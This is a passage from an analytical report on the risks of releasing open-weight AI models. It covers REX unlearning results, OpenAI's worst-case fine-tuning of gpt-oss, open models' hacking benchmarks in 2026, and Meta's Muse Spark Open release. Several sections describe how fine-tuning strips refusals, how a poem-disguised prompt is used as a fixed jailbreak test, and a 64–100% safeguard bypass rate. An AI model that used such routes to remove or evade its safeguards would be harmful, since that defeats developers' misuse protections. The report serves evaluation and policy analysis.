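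Before fine-tuning, REX was roughly level with the best methods that had not collapsed. It had the lowest hazardous score in three of the six cases and was within five points of the lowest in the other three. After fine-tuning, it had the lowest score in all six. For biology, the lowest competing scores were 76.0% in Qwen3.5, 75.6% in Intern-S2 and 60.8% in Gemma 4, and REX scored 33, 21 and 20 points lower.

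This comparison favors REX because its models had the private experts during fine-tuning, while the other methods have no comparable component to restore. When REX models are fine-tuned as a downloader would have to do it, without those experts, the lead shrinks to 13, 11 and 5 points. REX still leads on biology, but by far less than in the headline figures.

Some competing scores that barely moved are also less impressive than they look. NPO's score in Qwen3.5 went from 76.4% to 76.0%, but NPO had removed very little knowledge. RMU had removed much more, and its score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%.

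The nine methods tested did not include those most likely to challenge REX: *SEUF*, which was designed for MoE models; methods designed specifically to resist retraining; and Sondej and Yang's CIR. The claim that only REX preserves its removal is therefore limited to the methods tested, all of which change weights that stay in the published model.

### Computer security

The computer-security scores start at 51–59%, compared with 79–83% for biology, so there is less measurable knowledge to remove. The hazardous collection is also far smaller, and REX trained on only about 7 million tokens of it. After training, the new experts' routing share on hazardous text was 35–47%, well below the level for biology.

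| WMDP computer security, percent | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.6 | 58.9 | 50.8 |
| New experts deleted, no cleanup | 43.2 | 45.1 | 48.1 |
| New experts deleted, then cleanup | 28.2 | 26.3 | 29.4 |
| Cleanup alone, then fine-tuning | 43.5 | 44.7 | 37.6 |
| Deletion and cleanup, then fine-tuning without the experts | 35.9 | 35.9 | 35.7 |
| Fine-tuning with the experts present, then deletion | 27.3 | 29.8 | 34.0 |
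| Best of the nine other methods after fine-tuning | 40.6 | 40.1 | 35.5 |

After a downloader's fine-tuning, the scores stay below the level that deletion alone had left, which is a better result than for biology. But the effect of cleanup alone also lasted better here, so REX doesn't explain all of the improvement. In Gemma 4, deleting the experts lowered the score by less than three points, and after fine-tuning without the experts, REX did no better than the best of the nine other methods.

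The side effects were again concentrated in related subjects. Scores on MMLU's four computer-science subjects fell by 15 to 23 points after deletion and cleanup, while scores on other subjects fell by less than two. Gemma 4's GSM8K score also fell from 71.4% to 53.6%, although post-training later brought it back to 69.9%.

The general tests covered exam knowledge, science questions, everyday situations, school mathematics and following instructions. None measured programming, so the results would not show whether REX damaged the models' ability to write code.

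### A follow-up from the same laboratory, and the missing attack

No outside team appears to have published a replication of REX. The one follow-up, *Safin-1.5* (2026), comes from another team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, which applied the method to its own 35-billion-parameter model. The team added one set of 16 experts to each layer for both biology and computer security, so one deletion covered both subjects.

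The results were very similar. The biology score fell from 82.6% to 36.2% after deletion and cleanup. Fine-tuning with the experts present and then deleting them gave 40.8%, fine-tuning the reduced model gave 64.0%, and cleanup alone followed by fine-tuning gave 81.7%. The pattern is therefore less likely to be an accident of one model or one choice of settings, and the large gap between the developer's and the downloader's fine-tuning is not peculiar to Qwen3.5.

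*Safin-1.5* then trained the model to resist attempts to make it misbehave, again with the experts present. After the experts were deleted, the biology score was 43.7%. Safety training can contain hazardous material, such as dangerous requests and the answers they produced, and the team left the removable experts in place partly to keep this material out of the public weights.

Neither paper reports an attack with hazardous text like the one on the Deep Ignorance models. REX could also have used less demanding tests. For example, *Spectral Unlearning* (November 2026), a paper about unlearning methods that update each weight matrix as a whole, retrains its models on a random tenth of the unlearned text and measures how much of the rest comes back.

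In REX, the reduced Qwen3.5 already reached 63% without deliberately being given any biology text, so relevant papers would probably raise that figure, though how many it would need is unknown. Deletion would provide some of the durability of data filtering without a new training run if the model needed nearly as much text as one that had never learned the subject. If a few documents were enough, the missing billion weights would be little more of an obstacle than Chameleon's missing output rows.

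## gpt-oss: biological and cyber capability in one open release

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI trained copies of the model to be as dangerous as it could make them, one in biology and one in computer security. The REX papers include no deliberate attack of this kind. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data but describes no such filter for computer security, so the release allows a comparison of the two domains in one model.

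gpt-oss-120b is an MoE model that reads and writes only text. It has 116.8 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for each token, and it fits on a single processor with 80 GB of memory. OpenAI released a smaller version too, but concentrated its tests on this one.

### A filter for biology and none described for computer security

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a training set of trillions of tokens with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. OpenAI filtered it for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing its GPT-4o filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) adds that OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size.

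"Harmful content" is a broad term, so the filter may have caught some hacking material as well. But coding was one of the three stated priorities for the training data, and OpenAI later trained the model on many programming problems. OpenAI does not explain why it treated biology and cybersecurity differently. One likely reason is that the same text often serves both attackers and defenders. A bug report that explains how to crash a program is as useful for fixing the bug as for exploiting it.

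Wallace and colleagues checked whether halving gpt-oss's biology data had any effect. They compared it with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general scores and no such cut to its biology data. If the cut had mattered, gpt-oss should have done worse than o4-mini on biology tests. It did about as well, and they concluded that the cut had no substantial effect.

This comparison is weak evidence against filtering in general, since half of a large collection still covers most of a subject. It also doesn't test the GPT-4o filter, because the halving is the only difference in biology data that Wallace and colleagues mention.

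### OpenAI's attack on its own model

The researchers imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They first trained a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused dangerous requests and was about as capable as the original, which fits the earlier description of refusal training as suppression. They then trained one version further on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking challenges.

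They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had rated o3 below the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The table shows how the biology version did on OpenAI's four main tests.

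| Test | Expert score | Against experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | About level with all three |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 42% for the median expert | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek |
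| Finding errors in unpublished procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks from new technology, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High in either domain, and the company released it. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the release might add slightly to the biological capability available in open models but does not significantly advance the frontier. They did not fine-tune the other open models, so those models' worst-case capability is probably higher than their scores suggest, which supports this conclusion. They also warn against judging each release only by what it adds, because a series of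 releases could reach a dangerous level even if each one was only slightly more capable than the last.

The experiment by Wallace and colleagues is much less informative about whether the filter worked. Most of the improvement in biology came from ending refusals and adding the browser, which can supply facts that the weights lack, just as the Deep Ignorance models could use hazardous information in a prompt. OpenAI also did not train the model on the documents it had filtered out, which would have come closest to measuring how much effort it would take to restore the filtered knowledge. Wallace and colleagues say this training might have raised the model's ability further.

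### What outside reviewers questioned

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the nonprofit evaluator METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers marked as urgent. For example, it added training data on errors in laboratory procedures and built TroubleshootingBench, whose procedures are not available online.

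METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations and counts eight as implemented. Its main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or explain how it chose them. Outsiders can therefore see that the fine-tuned model usually scored below o3, but not how close either model was to those thresholds.

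This matters especially for ProtocolQA. METR points out that it was the only one of four biology evaluations on which o3 had not already beaten the expert score. A model's rating could therefore depend heavily on this test. One reviewer had recommended leaving ProtocolQA out of the criteria because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same information.

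The review was also narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether to release the model. It also did not ask about attackers with more resources than it had assumed, or about a biology company that might retrain the model extensively for legitimate work and publish the result. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to a confidential draft, but it did not change its conclusions.

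### Why the cyber version barely improved

OpenAI trained the cyber version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. It then tested the model on harder ones written for professionals. The model scored three points below o3, and its improvement over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error.

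OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded. To estimate how much further attempts would help, Wallace and colleagues used this formula:

share solved after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and α measures how independent the attempts are. If p is 10% and the attempts are fully independent (α = 1), at least one of 12 attempts succeeds 72% of the time. If the model tends to repeat the same mistakes and α is 0.5, that falls to 31%. For the professional challenges, the researchers estimated that reaching 75% would take 367 attempts. They consider that feasible for someone studying a copy of a program in private, but a likely deterrent to someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

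OpenAI also used five cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to combine several steps into a complete attack. It rated four as easy and one as medium. No model completed any of them unaided. The model card reports no success with hints either, though Wallace and colleagues suggest that hints sometimes helped.

Browsing and removing refusals both improved performance in biology but helped little on the cyber tasks. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The fine-tuned model didn't try to use its browser in 74% of attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%.

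In most of the failures Wallace and colleagues observed, the model managed its time badly, had trouble with its tools, made too little use of hints or gave up on promising approaches too soon, problems that have little to do with computer security. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to use tools over many steps, so the researchers were not surprised that training on hacking challenges added little. None of the several other methods they tried raised the scores by more than four points.

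This is fairly good evidence that hacking draws heavily on general programming, debugging and persistence. If gpt-oss had mainly lacked specialist facts, browsing should have helped more often. But the training set was small and contained no newly discovered flaws in real software, so better material might also have helped. A model that can't manage its tools may also fail before specialist knowledge matters. The result shows what limited gpt-oss in 2025, but a better agent may have different limits.

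Biology, too, requires skills as well as facts. gpt-oss did worst at finding errors in laboratory procedures, and extra training aimed at this skill did not bring it to the experts' level. But much of what it lacked was practical knowledge about particular materials and techniques, which a model doesn't need to write software. A developer can leave out a good deal of this knowledge and still publish a useful programming assistant.

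The skills behind hacking are much harder to remove from such an assistant. A model that couldn't trace an error through unfamiliar code, or keep trying after a failed attempt, would be a worse hacker, but few people would want it for programming. Deleting GRAM's cybersecurity module has this limitation, because ordinary programming skill remains in the core.

### Exams and tasks

An exam such as WMDP mostly measures what a model can recall or recognize. An agentic task gives the model a goal and tools, such as a command line, and lets it act over many steps, so it also measures whether the model can find and use information it can't recall.

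A model that can't answer an exam question about which programming mistake causes a certain kind of crash can still investigate the crash if it is given the program. It can run the program, read the error message and look up the function involved. If its first guess is wrong, it can change the code and try again within seconds. Computers give quick and fairly clear feedback, so general skill can make up for many missing facts. Laboratory work requires equipment and materials, results may take days, and it may be unclear which step went wrong. A missing fact is therefore likely to be a bigger obstacle in biology.

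A low WMDP computer-security score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model is bad at hacking. REX, for example, at first brought three models' scores close to chance, but its developers did not test whether those models could still find flaws in a program. An unlearning method may also disrupt how a model handles text that looks like a security paper while leaving its ability to read ordinary code intact.

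gpt-oss shows that the two kinds of test can diverge, though in the opposite direction. It scored 90% on MMLU and did very well on competitive programming problems, yet could not complete an easy cyber range. The best way to check for the reverse case would be to give agentic hacking tasks to a model before and after unlearning, and to use programming tasks to see what else it had lost.

### Open-weight models in 2026

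Open models have since become much better at these tasks. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public analysis of how far open models trail the best closed ones. The paper puts the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models from most of 2025.

The leading open model in that study was GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, it performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. It did less well on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. There it matched Opus 4.5, released less than seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI says it can't tell whether models stall because they lack security skill or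 because they can't sustain a long plan, so the uncertainty about gpt-oss also applies to much stronger models.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 in other subjects. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the following scores, in percent. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, and PortBench tests whether it can rewrite programs in another language. CTF-Archive contains capture-the-flag challenges, and GPQA is a difficult science exam.

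| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive | PortBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 21.4 | 39.3 | 41.7 | 91.4 |
| Opus 4.8 (closed) | 38.1 | 48.4 | 60.7 | 90.9 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 40.7 | 70.5 | 78.0 | 95.5 |
| Mythos Preview (closed) | 57.2 | 65.6 | 80.1 | 92.9 |

GLM-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.8 on GPQA, a test of science knowledge, but well below it in both programming and hacking. The four models rank in the same order on PortBench and ExploitBench, as one would expect if cyber ability depends largely on general skill with software. But four models are a very small sample, and GPQA is now too easy to separate them well.

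A few weeks later, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did better than GLM-5.2. In a joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, the same 10% success rate as in the example above. At that rate, a dozen independent attempts would probably include a success. A dozen runs with GLM-5.2 would cost about $550, based on AISI's estimate of $46 each.

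The Last Ones has no active defenders and a planted route through the network, so completing it does not show that a model could break into a well-protected company. Kimi K3 was also much weaker at building exploits, scoring 32.2% compared with an average of 76.2% for the top US models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). It never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome on ExploitBench, which the strongest models achieved in 20 of 41 cases on average.

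Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, narrowed this difference. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it could build complete exploits on its own and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, but other testers also found the model unusually capable. In September, CAISI rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's. In a test by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an open model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

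Closed models are still ahead. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compares GLM-5.3 with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest cyber range AISI had built. If the gap holds, an open model could do the same by mid-2027, but AISI cautions that its measurements do not predict whether open models will repeat the largest recent jumps.

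OpenAI's conclusion about cyber risk from gpt-oss was reasonable for that model, but it depended on the model's weaknesses in time management, tool use and persistence. Every developer of AI agents is trying to fix these weaknesses. Fixing them makes a model more useful for ordinary work and, apparently, better at hacking, so a developer can't rely on them as a safeguard for the next release.

The public evidence on open models' biological ability is much more limited. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the US models it tested. But CAISI scored only whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct. A model that lacked the knowledge could score equally well by inventing plausible details.

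Results for closed models suggest what open models may soon be able to do. In April 2026, SecureBio tested early versions of GPT-5.5 and found that they beat all its human expert scores on tests of biological knowledge, though the results on agentic biology tasks were less conclusive. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that open models generally trail closed ones by four to eight months. On that basis, the best open models could by now match experts on many of the same knowledge tests.

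That estimate assumes open models trail by the same amount in every subject. If a developer had successfully filtered out hazardous biology, its model should trail further there than in programming. Detecting this would require testing whether the model's biological answers are correct, then training it on the missing text to see how quickly the gap closes.

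## Muse Spark Open: what Meta's framework asks of an open release

On 15 October 2026, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has about seven times as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b. Meta had already offered earlier versions as closed products and tested them for biological, chemical and cyber risks. It had also published a policy on what it must do before an open release, so readers can compare what Meta did with what the policy requires.

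### From a closed launch to public weights

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. Its earlier Llama models had been open-weight, but Fortune (2026) described Muse Spark as primarily an in-house tool, at least for now. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said the Muse family would include new open source models (Ars Technica, *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark*, 2026).

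Two closed updates followed, 1.1 in July and 1.2 on 5 August. Meta described 1.2 as a coding-focused update with much more training compute for coding tasks (quoted in Willison, *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, 2026). Artificial Analysis scored 1.2 at 54 on a general capability index, compared with 43 for the April version (*Muse Spark 1.2*, 2026).

On 10 August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters. Meta made it by distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Hugging Face (2026) recommends it for private use on a person's own computer. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that when Muse Spark 1.3 appeared in early September, Meta would not say whether it would publish the weights.

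*Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by Meta's PyTorch team, describes Muse Spark Open as version 1.2 with additional safety training. It shares its base model with the closed 1.3. Meta therefore released a model closely related to its current product ten weeks after launching 1.2. It kept a more advanced system, Muse Wonder, proprietary. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta's Alexandr Wang cited security and performance as reasons.

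### What Meta found in the closed versions

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers the April version. Where refusals would have hidden the model's knowledge, Meta tested a "helpful-only" variant without alignment training. The table gives some of the scores, in percent. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in laboratory work with viruses.

| Test | Muse Spark | Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | Kimi K2.5 (open) | Llama 4 Maverick (open) |
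|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 88.4 | 90.1 | 86.8 | 85.9 |
| WMDP chemistry | 85.6 | 85.6 | 82.0 | 77.1 |
| WMDP computer security | 89.8 | 90.5 | Not given | Not given |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 49.7 | 46.9 | 41.6 | 26.1 |

Llama 4 Maverick, an earlier open-weight model from Meta, came within three points of Muse Spark on WMDP biology but scored about half as high on the virology test. WMDP no longer separates strong models from weaker ones very well, but it can still help show whether a developer has removed knowledge from a model.

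Meta also worked with the company Faculty to write 44 tasks based on steps that would normally stop an attacker. An answer counted as "possibly enabling" if it earned at least half the available points. Muse Spark reached that level on 10 of 15 chemical tasks, 8 of 16 biological tasks and 12 of 13 operational tasks, such as planning. The best of three open-weight models reached it on 8, 9 and 12 tasks, respectively.

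These results are hard to translate into real danger because domain experts sometimes disagreed about how to score the tasks and what score would make an attack more likely. The models had no tools, so Meta considers the scores a lower bound. Meta rated Muse Spark as "high risk" in chemistry and biology before safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would contribute substantially to a catastrophic attack.

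In April, Meta rated the cyber risk as moderate. The model solved 70% of isolated challenges but none of ten attacks that required several steps across a network. Irregular's *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found that the model could not yet complete full attack scenarios.

By July, Meta (2026) could not rule out that version 1.1 posed high risk before safeguards in either domain. In Irregular's *Assessing Muse Spark 1.1 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, version 1.1 solved short challenges at rates of 75% or more. Muse Spark Open comes from the next version, which had still more training in coding, so the April cyber scores probably understate what it can do.

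Meta's safeguards for the April model were refusals, long-term monitoring of users, and measures against persistent misuse. The hosted product refused 98% of 501 hazardous requests in BioTIER, a biosecurity test. Meta did not test malicious fine-tuning because it assumed users had no access to the weights, but anyone who downloads Muse Spark Open has that access.

### What differs in the public version

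The October posts describe one deliberate safety change, additional training that, according to PyTorch, should make the model harder to misuse when it runs without Meta's surrounding safeguards. As described, the public version differs in how readily it refuses. Neither post mentions filtered training data, deleted knowledge or a missing component.

The posts also give no WMDP, virology or hacking scores to compare with those of the closed versions. Meta refers readers to a model card for detailed results, promises a full evaluation report "soon", and says the safeguards were strong across the risk categories it measured.

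The hazardous knowledge is probably still in the weights. Refusal training normally leaves knowledge intact, and the April model's WMDP scores were close to those of its competitors, which would be surprising if Meta had removed much biology knowledge. The later versions could differ, since Meta has not published a full account of their training data. Outsiders could check by removing the refusals, rerunning the tests and comparing the scores with April's.

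Meta does not seem to have withheld any medium either. PyTorch lists text, images and audio as inputs and describes combined audio and video perception. The wiki article *Muse Spark (Meta AI)* on systems-analysis.ru describes the hosted version 1.1 as accepting text, images, video and PDFs but producing only text. The public version appears to accept at least as many types of input.

Neither October post mentions image or speech output. Meta's developer page *Muse Spark 1.3* lists Muse Image as a separate model. Meta disabled Chameleon's image output in 2024, but if Muse Spark never learned to produce images, Meta had no image output to disable. Keeping Muse Image out of the download would then withhold the backbone's part in generating images as well as an interface.

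### What the framework requires when weights become public

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. Meta issued version 2 the day before it launched Muse Spark. Its October announcement instead cites a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". This may be a new name or a new set of rules, so the rules Meta applied to Muse Spark Open may differ from version 2.

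Under Version 2, Meta rates a model's risk before safeguards as critical, high, or moderate or lower. Under the first version, from 2025, Meta would not release a high-risk model, but now it may if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta also made the high rating easier to reach by changing the main standard from whether a model could "uniquely enable" a threat scenario to whether it could "substantially contribute" to one.

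The new standard weakens one possible defence of an open release, which is that an existing open model can already help with an attack. A new model would then hardly enable the attack uniquely, but it could still contribute substantially. The framework also compares each catastrophic outcome with what people could achieve without general-purpose AI. Another open model did about as well on the 44 tasks. That is relevant to how much harm Muse Spark Open adds, but it wouldn't by itself lower Muse Spark Open's rating.

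#### New reports and new media

The framework's clearest requirement for a move from closed to open release is disclosure. Meta must promptly update its preparedness report after any change that materially alters its risk assessment, and the framework gives such a move as an example. Meta also promises a report for each frontier release "in a timely manner" but sets no deadline. It published the report on the April model 20 days after launch. Seven weeks after the release of Muse Spark Open, Meta did not appear to have published the full report it had promised.

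New input or output media can also trigger a report, but only if they materially increase a model's abilities in the risk areas the framework covers. Meta's examples of such media include vision, audio, speech and robot control. A chatbot voice that made large-scale scams much easier might need a new report, since the framework's cyber threats include scams involving impersonation, but a voice that was only more pleasant would not.

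Meta's framework covers catastrophic risks, and its main tests concern hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control of AI. Most harms that an image or voice component could cause if released, such as a fake picture or a single fraudulent phone call, are therefore outside it. A developer who left every output component out of a download would still have to address most of the risks the framework covers.

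#### Testing against someone who can change the model

For a closed model, Meta's framework considers attackers who try to get around refusals with carefully chosen prompts. For an open release, it also considers attackers who train the model further. Meta must do this training in each dangerous domain to estimate the most the model could do, much as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss.

In cybersecurity, this assessment starts with simple challenges, such as breaking into one vulnerable machine. If the model solves at least 75% of the challenges in any category within ten attempts, Meta provisionally rates it as high risk and moves on to harder tests. If attempts are independent, a 13% chance of success on each one is enough to reach that threshold. Meta confirms the rating if, for example, the model completes an attack on a realistic corporate network within ten attempts without setting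 off standard defences. For an open release, Meta must also run these tests on the model after fine-tuning.

The framework doesn't sort safeguards by whether they survive modification, even though its description of attackers makes this the obvious question. For biology and chemistry, it lists refusals trained into the model and systems that block dangerous answers. For cybersecurity, it adds rate limits, identity checks, logging and monitoring. All of these except the trained refusals depend on someone controlling access to the model, so people who download it can leave them out. The framework doesn't mention data filtering, unlearning or removable modules.

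The framework's numerical example for biology has the same weakness. In that example, a model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, and at least 40% of the time under each of a typical set of attacks. The hosted Muse Spark product comfortably exceeded both figures in April, but those attacks were fixed prompts, including a request disguised as a poem. A model could pass this test and still stop refusing after brief fine-tuning.

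Meta says that Muse Spark Open met its framework's thresholds for release. Under version 2, this would mean either that Meta found even the fine-tuned model was not high risk, or that the model's safeguards withstood further training well enough to keep the risk moderate. The first finding would be surprising in biology after the ratings in April and July. The second would be a major technical result, given how easily people have removed such safeguards from other models. In its October posts, Meta doesn't explain which it found.

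The model's size makes fine-tuning more expensive, but not prohibitively so. Muse Spark Open uses 14 times as many active weights per token as the Qwen3.5 model in the REX experiment, so training it on the same 250 million tokens would take about 140 A100-hours by the same rough estimate. Memory is a bigger obstacle, because even at one byte per weight the model fills 816 GB, more than ten 80 GB A100s can hold. A well-funded group could easily rent that much hardware. Meta's PyTorch team also released software for fine-tuning the model on the first day, so neither legitimate developers nor malicious ones have to write their own.

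### Ways to release less

A developer in Meta's position has several ways to limit what it gives away. The table shows which ones Meta used.

| Option | What Meta did | Risks it can reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Omit an output component | Announced no omission from Muse Spark Open | Misuse of images or voices |
| Release a smaller model | Muse Glimmer | Biological, chemical and cyber, to an uncertain degree |
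| Filter data before training | Announced no filter | Mainly biological and chemical |
| Delete modules that hold chosen knowledge | Announced no such modules | Mainly biological and chemical |
| Train the model to refuse | Muse Spark Open | Biological, chemical and cyber, while the refusals last |
| Keep the model closed | Muse Wonder | All of these, while the weights stay secure |

Muse Glimmer's size is a poor guide to how much hazardous biological knowledge it contains. Qwen3.5, which is only slightly larger, scored 83.2% on WMDP biology before REX changed it. A smaller model may be much worse at planning and long tasks, so reducing size could limit hacking more than it limits recall of biological facts. Distillation also lets a developer choose which of the larger model's abilities to train into the smaller one, and Meta could have left hazardous biology out. The announcement presents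 Glimmer as a convenient local model and does not describe it as a way to reduce these risks.

Glimmer may also fall outside the framework. Meta applies its rules to models that are especially capable in a dangerous domain or that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train. At six operations per weight per token, a 30-billion-parameter model would need to train on more than 500 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. Muse Spark Open is different because it is probably at least as capable as the April model, which Meta rated as high risk before safeguards.

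The ten-week wait before publishing version 1.2 was another partial measure. While a model is closed, its developer can see how people try to misuse it and improve its refusals before releasing weights that can't be recalled. Meta's framework calls for preparedness reports to include evidence from earlier deployments. But a delay does not remove hazardous knowledge from the model, and it helps defenders only if they use the time to prepare.

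Meta would have had to choose filtering or removable modules before training. By October, it could have tried a method such as REX on the finished model, but the REX results suggest that much of the knowledge would have remained. For a future Muse model, Meta could train a version without hazardous biology for download and a complete one for its own service. Deep Ignorance showed that filtering can exclude hazardous biology with little loss on general tests, although its models were far smaller.

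Meta built Muse Spark Open for coding and work as an agent, so most of its users would lose little if Meta left out hazardous knowledge. But hacking ability would be much harder to leave out, as with gpt-oss. PyTorch promotes the model's ability to debug, understand large codebases and correct its own mistakes over long tasks, which are skills that a hacker would also want.

### Meta's reasons for openness and the objections

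Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* argues for distributing superintelligence widely instead of centralizing it, so that each person can direct it. Meta's October announcement adds that people should be free to run advanced models at home. Muse Spark Open can run on two Apple desktop computers, where no provider can monitor or withdraw it. This benefits people with confidential documents, but it also removes the safeguards that depended on monitoring.

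Meta also argues in its framework that openness helps safety research, because outsiders can inspect and test a public model themselves. This argument is stronger for Muse Spark Open than for most models, since Meta's announcements left out the scores that would show what knowledge the model contains. But outsiders may find problems too late to affect the decision to release it, because Meta cannot recall the weights.

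The developer Addy Osmani wrote that he understood why Muse Spark launched as a closed model but hoped Meta would reconsider. He described many developers' reaction as a sense of loss. Meta later published the weights under its own license, which limits commercial use. Muse Glimmer has the much more permissive Apache 2.0 license.

The main objection to openness is that its risks are permanent, while its safeguards may not last. Casper and colleagues' warning about fine-tuning and Wallace and colleagues' warning about a series of small increases in capability both apply to Muse Spark Open, although neither group was writing about it. The warning about small increases matters especially if Meta mainly defends the release by arguing that other open models are about as capable.

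Meta's choices also weaken its argument about centralization. If wide access protects society from a few companies holding too much power, access to the strongest systems matters most. Meta kept Muse Wonder closed and published an older, weaker model. That may be a sensible response to the risks, but Meta still controls the stronger one.
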